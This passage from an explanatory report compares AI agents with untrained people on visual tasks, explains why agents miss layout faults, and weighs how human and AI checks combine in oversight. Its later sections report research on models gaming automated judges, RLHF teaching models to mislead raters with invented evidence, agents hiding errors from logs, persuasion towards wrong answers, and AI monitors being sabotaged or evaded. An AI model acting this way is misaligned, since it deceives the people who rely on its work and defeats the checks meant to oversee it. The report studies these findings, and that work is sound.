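| Friends or strangers, from video | 60.9% alone, 71.9% by majority | None | 66.7%, 2026 | No clear lead overall; open for visible cues |
| Counting objects in pictures | 94.0% | None on the same tests | 82.7%, September 2026 | Narrowing |
| Children's visual puzzles | 94.1% | 49.7%, January 2026 | 68.5%, 2026 | Narrowing |
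| Sliders, splitters and drag-and-drop | An annotator did every task | None | Under 60%, spring 2026 models | Open when last measured |
| Collecting views of a 3D scene (*Seeking in Space*) | Reference from supplied views | None | Below the reference, November 2026 | Open, indirect evidence |
| Layout faults | Not tested | None | Best commercial models miss more than half | Unknown |

The gap has closed on four tests. This took about two years each on SimpleBench and OSWorld, counting from the first scores in the table, at most 14 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Four tests are too few to establish a trend, and developers may have worked especially hard on the ARC tests because they are famous. But anyone relying on a human lead should expect that it could disappear within a few months, perhaps between annual reviews.

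Progress can also slow as agents approach human performance. On SimpleBench, the best score rose by 35 points between o1-preview and November 2025, but by only five or six in the next seven months. An agent may therefore remain slightly worse than people long after most of the gap has closed. Even when its average score passes theirs, it can still make mistakes that most people would catch, as the leading models do on Humanity's First Exam.

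New tests will keep showing new gaps. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If models do badly on it at first, that won't mean the older gaps have come back.

Cheaper models may still be far behind untrained people where the best models have caught up. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Grok 4.7 had scored 10.1% in September. Some of these models might do better in another harness, but a company can't judge its own agents by the record score if they run on a cheap model or in a harness that discards the model's reasoning after each step.

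The practical approach is to remeasure the gap whenever the model or the harness changes, using cases from one's own work. A small set is enough to notice a large change. If an agent used to fail 15 out of 50 cases and now fails none, its true failure rate on similar cases is probably below 6%, and a person who checks every case will find few errors. If it still fails ten, checking every case is still worth the person's time, regardless of the latest record score.

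## Why do agents miss what people see at once?

Some human leads over agents vanished within months while others have lasted, and the cause of a gap gives some idea of how long it will last. If an agent misses a cut-off label because its harness never supplied a screenshot, a small change to the harness may fix the problem. An agent that misses the label even with the screenshot may need a different model. Researchers have proposed several causes, and a single failure may have more than one.

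### How a picture becomes tokens

When someone uploads a picture, the service first resizes it to fit the service's size limits. In most multimodal models, a vision encoder then divides the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers that describes its content. A projector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens with the question and writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word.

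For every new token, the model gives a weight to each earlier token, visual or written, and draws most on those with the highest weights, a process called attention. The visual tokens stay the same, but the weights change with each new token, so a model could attend to one end of a rope, write down the first crossing, and then attend to the next stretch. Zhang and colleagues accept this possibility, so they tested what models do instead of inferring it from the models' design.

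Some newer models have no separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) found that the early and middle layers of these models perform the same conversion instead.

### Do models look back at the picture?

Open models, at least, mostly don't keep attending to the picture as they generate text. Researchers can inspect these models' inner workings, and Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured attention in eight of them. Attention to the picture peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text kept rising.

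A high weight doesn't prove that a token affected the answer, so they also deleted all the visual tokens partway through. Deleting them after 50 tokens cut Qwen3-VL-32B's score on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, from 51.6% to 27.9%. After 200 tokens, the score fell only to 46.0%. On WeMath, a mathematics test, deletion after 200 tokens made almost no difference (74.3% against 73.6%). But a geometry problem may need only a few facts from its diagram, whereas tracing a rope needs the picture until the end. So the experiment shows that models can often do without the picture, but it doesn't show that they would ignore it when they need it.

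*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. The researchers let a model reason about a picture, then swapped in a very similar one with a different right answer and added a remark such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's text. People could reliably see the differences between the paired pictures. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the new picture, but 34.1% after the swap. When a user's message asked it to check again, with the earlier reasoning still in place, it scored 85.4%.

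The visual tokens therefore contained the answer, but the model wasn't using them. Doubling the attention weights on the picture raised a smaller model's score from 36.6% to 54.8%, which supports this conclusion. Models wrote remarks like "let me check the figure" in 87% to 97% of their answers, though some did so only when prompted. A reviewer who reads such a remark in an agent's log shouldn't take it as evidence that the agent checked the figure.

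A new screenshot gives an agent new visual tokens, which may prompt it to look, as a user's message does. The agent that accepted a route through a hedge shows that this isn't always enough. *ReGround* (2026), a study of models that re-examine pictures, found that the quality of the model's diagnosis is key to whether a second look helps.

### Small details and image resolution

A person can lean closer to make out a small detail, but a model can't get the same effect by shifting its attention, because a small object may occupy only one or two visual tokens.

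In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2,753 questions that three small open models answered incorrectly from the whole picture but correctly after seeing an enlarged view of the relevant region. They then tested whether the models could succeed with less help. In the hardest condition, where the model's first view had a seventeenth of the original pixels, giving it the region's existing visual tokens again fixed 4% to 19% of the failures. Enlarging the pixels it had already received and encoding them again fixed 47% to 73%. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%.

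So the models often had the pixels but had encoded them too coarsely. A harness can correct this by enlarging the relevant part of the picture, if that part can be located. Ge and colleagues supplied the right region, but when the models had to propose one from the coarse view, their boxes covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

Commercial models seem to be better at finding the region to enlarge. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked small and mid-sized models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 601 questions about small details in large photos. Cutting each photo into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 points. When the models instead chose one region to enlarge, they did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 83.0%.

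Part of this gain comes from undoing the service's resizing. Claude receives an 8,000-by-6,000-pixel photo shrunk to less than a third of its original width, so a car 20 pixels wide becomes about 6 pixels wide. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% on whole photos and 83.7% on photos split into tiles, mostly because tiles avoid these rejections. Counting each rejection as a failure to see would badly underrate the model.

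Resizing is a less likely explanation for faults in ordinary screenshots, because a laptop screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is within Claude's limits and Claude receives it at full size. But if a single screenshot of a long web page is 8,000 pixels tall, Claude receives it at about a third of its size, and capital letters 11 pixels high shrink to about 3.5. In the tests by Vohra and Xu, the two Claude models needed capitals 4.2 and 4.7 pixels high to read a printed code half the time. An agent that checks a long page in one screenshot may therefore be unable to read the text, and should scroll through the page instead.

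The models also differ in how they respond when a detail is lost. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo. In about half of these cases, the Claude and Gemini models answered that they couldn't tell. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, and the Claude models did so in 5% to 9%.

### Do models lose what they can't name?

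Another explanation is that models turn what they see into words and reason about the words. This works for a star or a bicycle pedal, but not for a shape that has no name.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with matching tasks. One picture has a marked item, and the model must find the same item among four candidates in another picture, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Some items have familiar names and others don't, such as the joint between a bicycle's handlebars and stem. The paper also tests shapes and faces. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

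| Item to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Match by internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object part with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object part without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shape | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggle | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrity's face | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown face | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

For the last column, the researchers compared the numbers inside the model for the marked item with those for each candidate. They counted how often the right candidate was the closest, regardless of what the model wrote. For squiggles, it was the closest 86.1% of the time, so the model had much of the information it needed but often failed to use it.

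Names explain only part of the difference. With written reasoning, the model did 17 points worse on unnamed object parts than on named ones. The internal match was also 7 points worse for unnamed parts, which suggests they are somewhat harder to tell apart anyway.

The best evidence that names matter comes from teaching them to a model. Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller model, matched 29.0% of the squiggles at first. It matched 86.0% after it learned to name each one with an ordinary noun, such as "cup" or "anchor", and 62.8% when the names were meaningless strings of letters and digits instead.

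But models can learn to compare shapes without names. When the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of pictures with squiggles, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles. It also matched 99.0% of simple mazes and 62.8% of the most complex ones, though it had never trained on mazes. Models' reliance on words therefore seems to come from their training rather than from a limit of their design.

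The experiments used small models and included no human scores, so they can't show how much of the gap between people and frontier agents this habit explains. But the results for layout changes in the *DiffSpot* test fit the pattern. Models were much better at finding changes to a page's wording than changes to a colour gradient, which are hard to put into words.

### Working from code instead of the screen

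Some agents miss a fault because they never look at the page. In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab reported on more than 15 applications its researchers had built with five coding tools. Users ask for changes based on what they see, while the agent works from the code. In one example, a user asked for a calendar in a grid, and the agent produced the right dates but displayed them in a single vertical line.

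In another example, a user clicks a button to summarise a journal entry, and the screen stays on "Generating..." indefinitely. The code caught the error and logged it in the developer console, which most users never open. Anyone waiting for the summary can see something is wrong, but an agent that only checks whether the program crashes will miss the problem.

DAPLab attributes the layout failures to agents being unable to see the interface. It tested the tools in November 2025, and many agents can now take screenshots. The debugging experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that screenshots help, but the commercial models in the ScreenProof test had them and still missed most of the faults, so being unable to see the interface can't be the only reason agents miss faults.

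Reviewers can usually tell these cases apart by checking the agent's log, which shows whether the agent ever displayed the page at a window size where the fault was visible.

### Does training reward a good-looking page?

In much of their training, coding agents attempt tasks, and developers reinforce whatever earns a high score. A program can't easily test whether a page looks right, so developers use another model to judge it.

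*The Verification Horizon*, by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026), reports how well such judges work. The team gave a judge the code and screenshots from 671 web development tasks attempted by eight models. The judge scored each result against a checklist that averaged about 26 items. About 38% of the items concerned function, and 26% concerned visual quality or layout.

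The judge ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 (1 means identical orders). But when comparing two individual results, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Random guessing between two options would agree about 50% of the time, so the comparisons presumably also allowed ties.

Both findings can be true because errors average out over many tasks. If a judge picks the better model's page in only 55% of comparisons, its total over 671 independent tasks will still favor the better model more than 99% of the time. Averaging helps less in training, where the judge's verdicts determine which attempts at a particular task are reinforced.

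Models can also learn to exploit the judge. When the judge saw only the code and still screenshots, models in training raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. Code length stayed stable with a second judge, which has a browser click through the page and examines recordings of what happens. Training a model on the best of four attempts, as selected by the second judge, raised its score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. Since this judge checks function as well as looks, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better-looking pages.

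The problem may start earlier, when models learn to predict the text that accompanies pictures. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examined models that learn without a ready-made visual encoder. For screenshots, the picture accounted for only 3% of the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), compared with 52% for models with a ready-made encoder. A model without one can get much better at predicting the text of screenshots while learning little from the pictures.

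This evidence doesn't prove that weak rewards cause agents to miss layout faults. The strongest support is that the small model ProofJudge improved greatly after Sun and colleagues trained it on faults with known answers. But it still missed most of the inconsistent elements, so a clear reward isn't always enough.

### What does more reasoning buy?

Written reasoning helps when the model can put the relevant details into words. In the matching tasks, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 11.5 points on named object parts but lowered it by 19.4 points on squiggles. The model described the squiggles inaccurately and then relied on those descriptions.

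Long reasoning can also make a model rely less on the picture. In the swap test by Shi and colleagues, the version of Qwen3-VL-32B trained for long reasoning lost 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version. The models did worse as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. On ActiveVision, using far more reasoning barely raised the scores.

Reasoning is more useful when it leads the agent to look at the picture in a new way or measure something in it. For example, an agent can enlarge a region, count objects with a program or open the page in a narrow window. Such tools helped the ActiveVision agents far more than extra reasoning did, but an agent still has to notice when a tool has gone wrong. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) concludes that processing a picture again is unlikely to recover evidence when the model's perception is inadequate.

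### How to tell the causes apart

A tester could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, much as Ge and colleagues did. The tester could collect pages where an agent left a fault that people noticed, then give the same agent each kind of help separately.

| Help given to the agent | Likely cause if this is enough |
|---|---|
| A screenshot at a window size where the fault is visible | It was working only from code |
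| A new message asking it to check the screenshot again | It had stopped attending to the picture |
| An enlarged crop made from the pixels it already had | The encoding was too coarse |
| A crop from the original, full-size screenshot | Resizing had removed the detail |
| The name of the property to compare, such as the roundness of the buttons | It had no words for the difference |
| Training on similar faults with known answers | Earlier training had not taught the skill |

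The tester would also need to give the same help on pages without faults, because an agent that reports more faults will find more real ones by chance. Crops of random regions would show whether a crop helps because it enlarges the details or because it shows the agent where to look. No published study appears to include this whole series of tests on the same pages.

### Which gaps are likely to close soon?

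Gaps caused by the set-up can close without a new model. A developer can supply screenshots, enlarge small regions and keep the agent's reasoning between steps, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Some of these changes raise the cost per task, so cheap agents may lack them for longer.

Gaps caused by reliance on words should also close quickly wherever a program can generate examples with known answers, as it can for ropes, mazes, crowded scenes and planted layout faults. Line-tracing scores on HumanSightBench jumped within two months, which shows how fast such a skill can improve, although the cause can't be determined from the scores alone. Some of the improvement may carry over to other tasks. After training on squiggles alone, Qwen3-VL-2B also did 16 points better at matching faces.

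The gap will probably last longest where nobody can generate the right answer automatically. A program can deliberately make parts of a page overlap, but it can't easily produce every fault that the person who asked for the page might see. As long as automatic judges agree with people so rarely on individual pages, developers have no cheap way to train agents to catch these faults, and agents will probably keep delivering pages with problems that users notice.

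## How much of oversight can rest on what an untrained person can see?

If agents keep delivering pages with faults that users notice, ordinary people could do part of the checking. The argument for relying on them is that they can recognise a fault without being able to do the agent's work, that they are most useful where their mistakes differ from a model's, and that they are easy to find in large numbers. The main objection is that they can't see the most dangerous faults. An agent trained to satisfy people who see only the surface may also improve only the surface.

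### Recognising a fault without the agent's skill

Recognising a bad result is often easier than producing a good one. Someone who can't write a maze-solving program can still see that its route crosses a hedge. The same can be true of an agent's plans. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people from an online pool judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, with three people per item. Without help, these groups of three recognised 89.7% of the detailed plans that would have been unsafe for an agent to carry out.

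This works only if the checker knows enough to see that something is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

| Task | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
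| Spotting sabotage in records of agents' work (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

People's lead on Hidden Agenda is one item out of 60. SHADE-Arena is the closest of these tasks to overseeing an agent, and people did much worse on it than a small model. People answered the questions themselves rather than reviewing an agent's answers, which might have been easier. But someone who can't tell which answer to a chemistry question is right will rarely know that an agent chose the wrong one.

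A checker also has to leave good work alone. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, although it gave them no new information. A checker's unfounded doubt can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Do people make different mistakes from models?

A second checker who misses the same faults as the first adds nothing. Shi, Christ and colleagues measured the overlap in mistakes using a correlation that equals 1 if two sources are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, so on these tasks people's judgments added more new information than a second model's did.

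The groups of three and Sonnet still often failed on the same items. Both were wrong on 22% of all items, and on another 12.7% the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. So the groups got the right answer on only about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the corresponding figure was about 29%. Shi, Christ and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and models find hard, so these figures don't show how many of an agent's everyday mistakes people would catch.

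On 15.5% of all items, people were wrong and Sonnet was right. Letting people overrule Sonnet every time they disagreed with it would have added slightly more errors than it corrected.

Neither study tested how well people see. Models may share even more of their mistakes on pictures. For example, four models all misread the speech bubble in the same way. But nobody has measured how often models make the same mistakes about layout faults.

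### What large numbers of people can add

Untrained people are available. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, recruited 475 people for a single round of ratings. Across the study, people made 13 to 25 ratings an hour. At the $15 an hour that Shi, Christ and colleagues paid, each rating would cost $0.60 to $1.15. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but more than a hundred times what Gemini 4 Argon cost per page in the ScreenProof test.

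The supply of raters is limited too. For one set of experiments, Jain and colleagues wanted 256 hours of rating per experiment over three days but got only 185 on average, because each group had about 80 active raters. They also selected raters for general competence, so the results may overstate how well an ordinary adult would do.

Adding people helps when they make different mistakes, because a majority vote can correct one person's carelessness. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But voting can't supply knowledge that most of the group lacks, and on the sabotage task, Xu and colleagues found that individuals scored 43.8% and the majority 42.2%.

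### Faults that take expertise to find

Some serious faults don't show in how the work looks or reads. A shop's order page may look perfect but show another customer's orders to anyone who changes a number in the web address. A proof may read smoothly but contain a step that doesn't follow. An agent may report that it ran all the tests when it skipped half of them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, gives an example from software in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff inspected 15 of the agent's submissions, including four that had passed, and concluded that none was ready to use.

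All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one still didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the average time the original developers took per task.

One of the 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. An untrained person could try the function and see whether the emoji stay intact, but wouldn't know which unusual cases the tests should cover or what the project's documentation requires.

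The study tested an early-2025 agent in a basic harness, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

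Their reasons included poor style, damage elsewhere in the program and failure to solve the problem. A user might notice some of the damage, but probably not the poor style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers.

Automatic tests can make the opposite mistake. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change. A correct solution that works differently may fail, and it takes an expert to recognise that it is correct.

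### What happens when approval becomes the goal?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

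For the reading task, the researchers tried predicting approval from people's judgments of similar answers and from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, people in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
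|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. After training on judgments of similar answers, the reading model misled people so well that 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, worse than chance.

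The reading model learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. Before training, the programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote. After training, some passed all three to five tests that people wrote, and the code was harder to read. The students spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

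The experiment is old, and its models were tiny by current standards. The raters had relevant experience, so the experiment doesn't show how untrained people would have done. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the misleading answers.

For layout faults, the danger depends on what people are approving. If they reward a page because they can read every label, the model has to make the labels readable, at least at the window sizes they use. But if they also approve the payment system behind the page because the page looks tidy, the model can get that approval without making payments work.

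*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simple case in which an agent runs commands on a computer and human raters see only a log of the output. The agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If raters rarely suspect this, a failed step looks harmless, and RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. In another version, RLHF trains the agent to produce a needlessly long log, because raters would otherwise underrate its work. These results are mathematical, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

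### Can models talk people out of what they know?

Later experiments tested persuasion more directly by having models argue for particular answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better at steering people towards wrong answers than human persuaders who had a financial incentive.

Models can even sway people on questions of common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to everyday questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's reasons for or against an answer, and those reasons could make implausible answers seem more plausible. An agent's explanation might likewise lead people to accept a crowded page, though the study didn't test this.

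Feedback on a model's past answers gives people some protection against being misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions. People who learned whether earlier answers had been right relied less on a model that had usually been unhelpful, but its arguments still partly obscured its poor record. Someone who checks an agent's work without learning which verdicts were right lacks that protection.

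These studies show how persuasive a model can be when it has to defend an answer, but they don't show how often an agent misleads its checkers in ordinary work.

### Three views of what people should do

One view is that ordinary people are the reference for perception. If a page is for the general public, no expert or model can overrule the public on whether they can read it. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are right by definition about what people prefer. This gives untrained people authority only over what they can see and what they want, and doesn't qualify them to approve the code behind a page.

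AI may be able to help people check work that would otherwise be too hard for them. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences written by Google's Gemini models, using an AI fact-checker with a search engine. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was lowest, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quoted evidence. The evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

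Also showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, it brought no clear benefit. With practice, people got better without help, and the evidence stopped making a difference. By then, showing them the full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

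Shi, Christ and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave people either a list of three possible answers with reasons or a version of the task that the AI had split into parts and mostly filled in. On items that the model got wrong, accuracy fell from about 37% to 21% with the list and from 36% to 22% with the parts. Both groups also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 81.2% and 84.9% respectively, instead of 89.7%. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but the drops are large. This kind of help seems to make people's mistakes more like the model's, which removes much of the reason for asking people.

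Splitting the task also didn't help detect deception in the study by Xu and colleagues. They suspect this is because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive.

The remaining view is that AI should check AI. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Such a monitor is cheap to run and can read far more code than a person. But models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and Jain and colleagues warn that a more capable AI checker might deliberately sabotage the check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

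These views are compatible because they apply to different faults. The case for using untrained people is strongest where they can judge the result directly. For hidden faults, the help tested so far hasn't enabled them to replace experts, and AI monitors and automatic tests can cover far more of the work than experts have time for.

### Who or what can find each fault?

The table sorts faults by the kind of check that can find them. The entries are judgments based on the evidence. The entries for layout faults are uncertain because of the lack of tests on untrained people. The entries for security holes and proofs reflect what each check can inspect, not measured success rates.

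| Fault | Untrained person | Expert | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off label or overlapping text | Probably, at the right window size | Yes | Partly; it may flag intended overlaps |
| Wrong path or count in a picture | Usually, given enough time | Usually | Only with a known answer |
| Button that does nothing | Yes, by clicking it | Yes | Yes, if it checks the button's effect |
| Tiny unintended change to a page | Often not | Often not | Yes, by comparing pixels with the old version |
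| False claim that a job is done | Only if the result is visible to them | Usually, with access to the records | Yes, if it checks the outcome |
| Code that works but is hard to maintain | No | Usually, though experts disagree | Only formatting and similar rules |
| Subtle security hole | No | Sometimes | Mainly known types |
| Wrong step in a proof | No | Often | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean |
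| Harmful action that leaves no trace in the result or the records | No | No | No |

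## When does adding a non-expert's check improve the result?

An untrained person who can recognise a cut-off label will still miss some, and will sometimes report a fault where there is none. Whether their check is worth adding depends on how often they make each mistake, how many of the agent's pages are faulty, and whether something else has already checked those pages.

### The arithmetic of checking

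Three numbers describe a check:

- p is the share of items that are faulty.
- r is the checker's recall, the share of faulty items that the checker finds.
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of clean items that the checker flags.

For N items, the results are:

- faults found = N × p × r
- faults that escape = N × p × (1 − r)
- false alarms = N × (1 − p) × f

In this invented example, an agent delivers 1,000 pages, and 100 of them have a fault. An AI critic, a model that inspects the agent's pages, finds 40% of the faults and flags 20% of the clean pages. A person finds 90% of the faults and flags 5% of the clean pages. The critic's numbers are close to those Sun and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Argon on inserted layout faults. The person's are a guess, because nobody has measured them.

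| Who checks | Pages the person reads | Faults found | Faults that escape | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0 | 40 | 60 | 180 |
| Person on every page | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Person only on the pages the critic flags | 220 | 36 | 64 | 9 |
| Critic's flags stand, and the person checks the other pages | 780 | 94 | 6 | 216 |

In the third row, the critic flags 40 faulty pages and 180 clean ones. The person confirms 36 of the 40 and wrongly confirms 9 of the 180. In the fourth row, the person finds 54 of the 60 faults that the critic missed.

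The person is equally good in every row, but more faults escape when the person sees only the flagged pages than when the critic works alone. The person can't find faults on pages the critic didn't flag, so their joint recall is the critic's recall times the person's, 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Replacing this person with a perfect one would catch only four more faulty pages. Raising the critic's recall from 40% to 60% would catch 18 more.

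The filter is somewhat useful. With it, the person finds one fault for every six pages read, compared with one for every 11 when reading everything, and dismisses 171 of the critic's 180 false alarms. But a pass from this critic is only weak evidence that a page is sound, since 60 of the 780 pages it passes (7.7%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all pages.

### What if the person and the critic make the same mistakes?

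The table's figures hold only if the person is just as likely to find a fault the critic missed as one it found. Suppose instead that the ten faults the person misses are all among the 60 the critic misses. If the person checks only the flagged pages, 60 faults escape instead of 64. But if the critic's flags stand and the person checks only the unflagged pages, ten escape instead of six. The person working alone would also miss ten, but would raise far fewer false alarms.

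At the other extreme, the person's ten misses are all among the 40 faults that the critic finds. Together they catch all 100 faults, but if the person sees only the critic's flags and can dismiss them, 70 escape. Shared blind spots therefore slightly improve the result when the person only confirms the critic's flags, but they remove the benefit of a second opinion.

False alarms can overlap too. If the person and the critic would both wrongly flag the same 45 pages, the person will dismiss none of them, so the filtered check produces 45 false alarms instead of nine.

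The same reasoning applies to two people. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of inspectors who each find 70% of the faults. Two would find 91% together and three would find 97.3%, but only if they work completely independently. People rarely do so when they know that someone else is also checking.

If the person's recall in the example falls from 90% to 70%, the number of faults that escape a check of every page triples, from 10 to 30. With the filter, the number rises only from 64 to 72, because the critic's misses already account for most of the escaped faults. If the critic's flags are accepted without review and the person checks the remaining pages, the number rises from 6 to 18.

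### Do people and AI do better together?

In the example, the person is a much better checker than the critic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that it matters a great deal whether the person or the AI is stronger. The paper pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

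Hedges' g makes such different experiments comparable by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than AI alone, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When AI alone did better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

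Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People achieved most of that possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they too often overruled the AI when it was right or followed it when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

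Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, which includes language models. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

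The same analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a job. It also found that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Both are only associations, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

These results support using people to catch faults that they see better than the agent does, and they are evidence against letting people overrule an agent on questions it answers better. The averages don't mean that human checks are generally harmful. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The analysis also compared each combination with the person or the AI, whichever turned out to be better, and a manager can choose the better one only after someone has measured both.

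The experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and got no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

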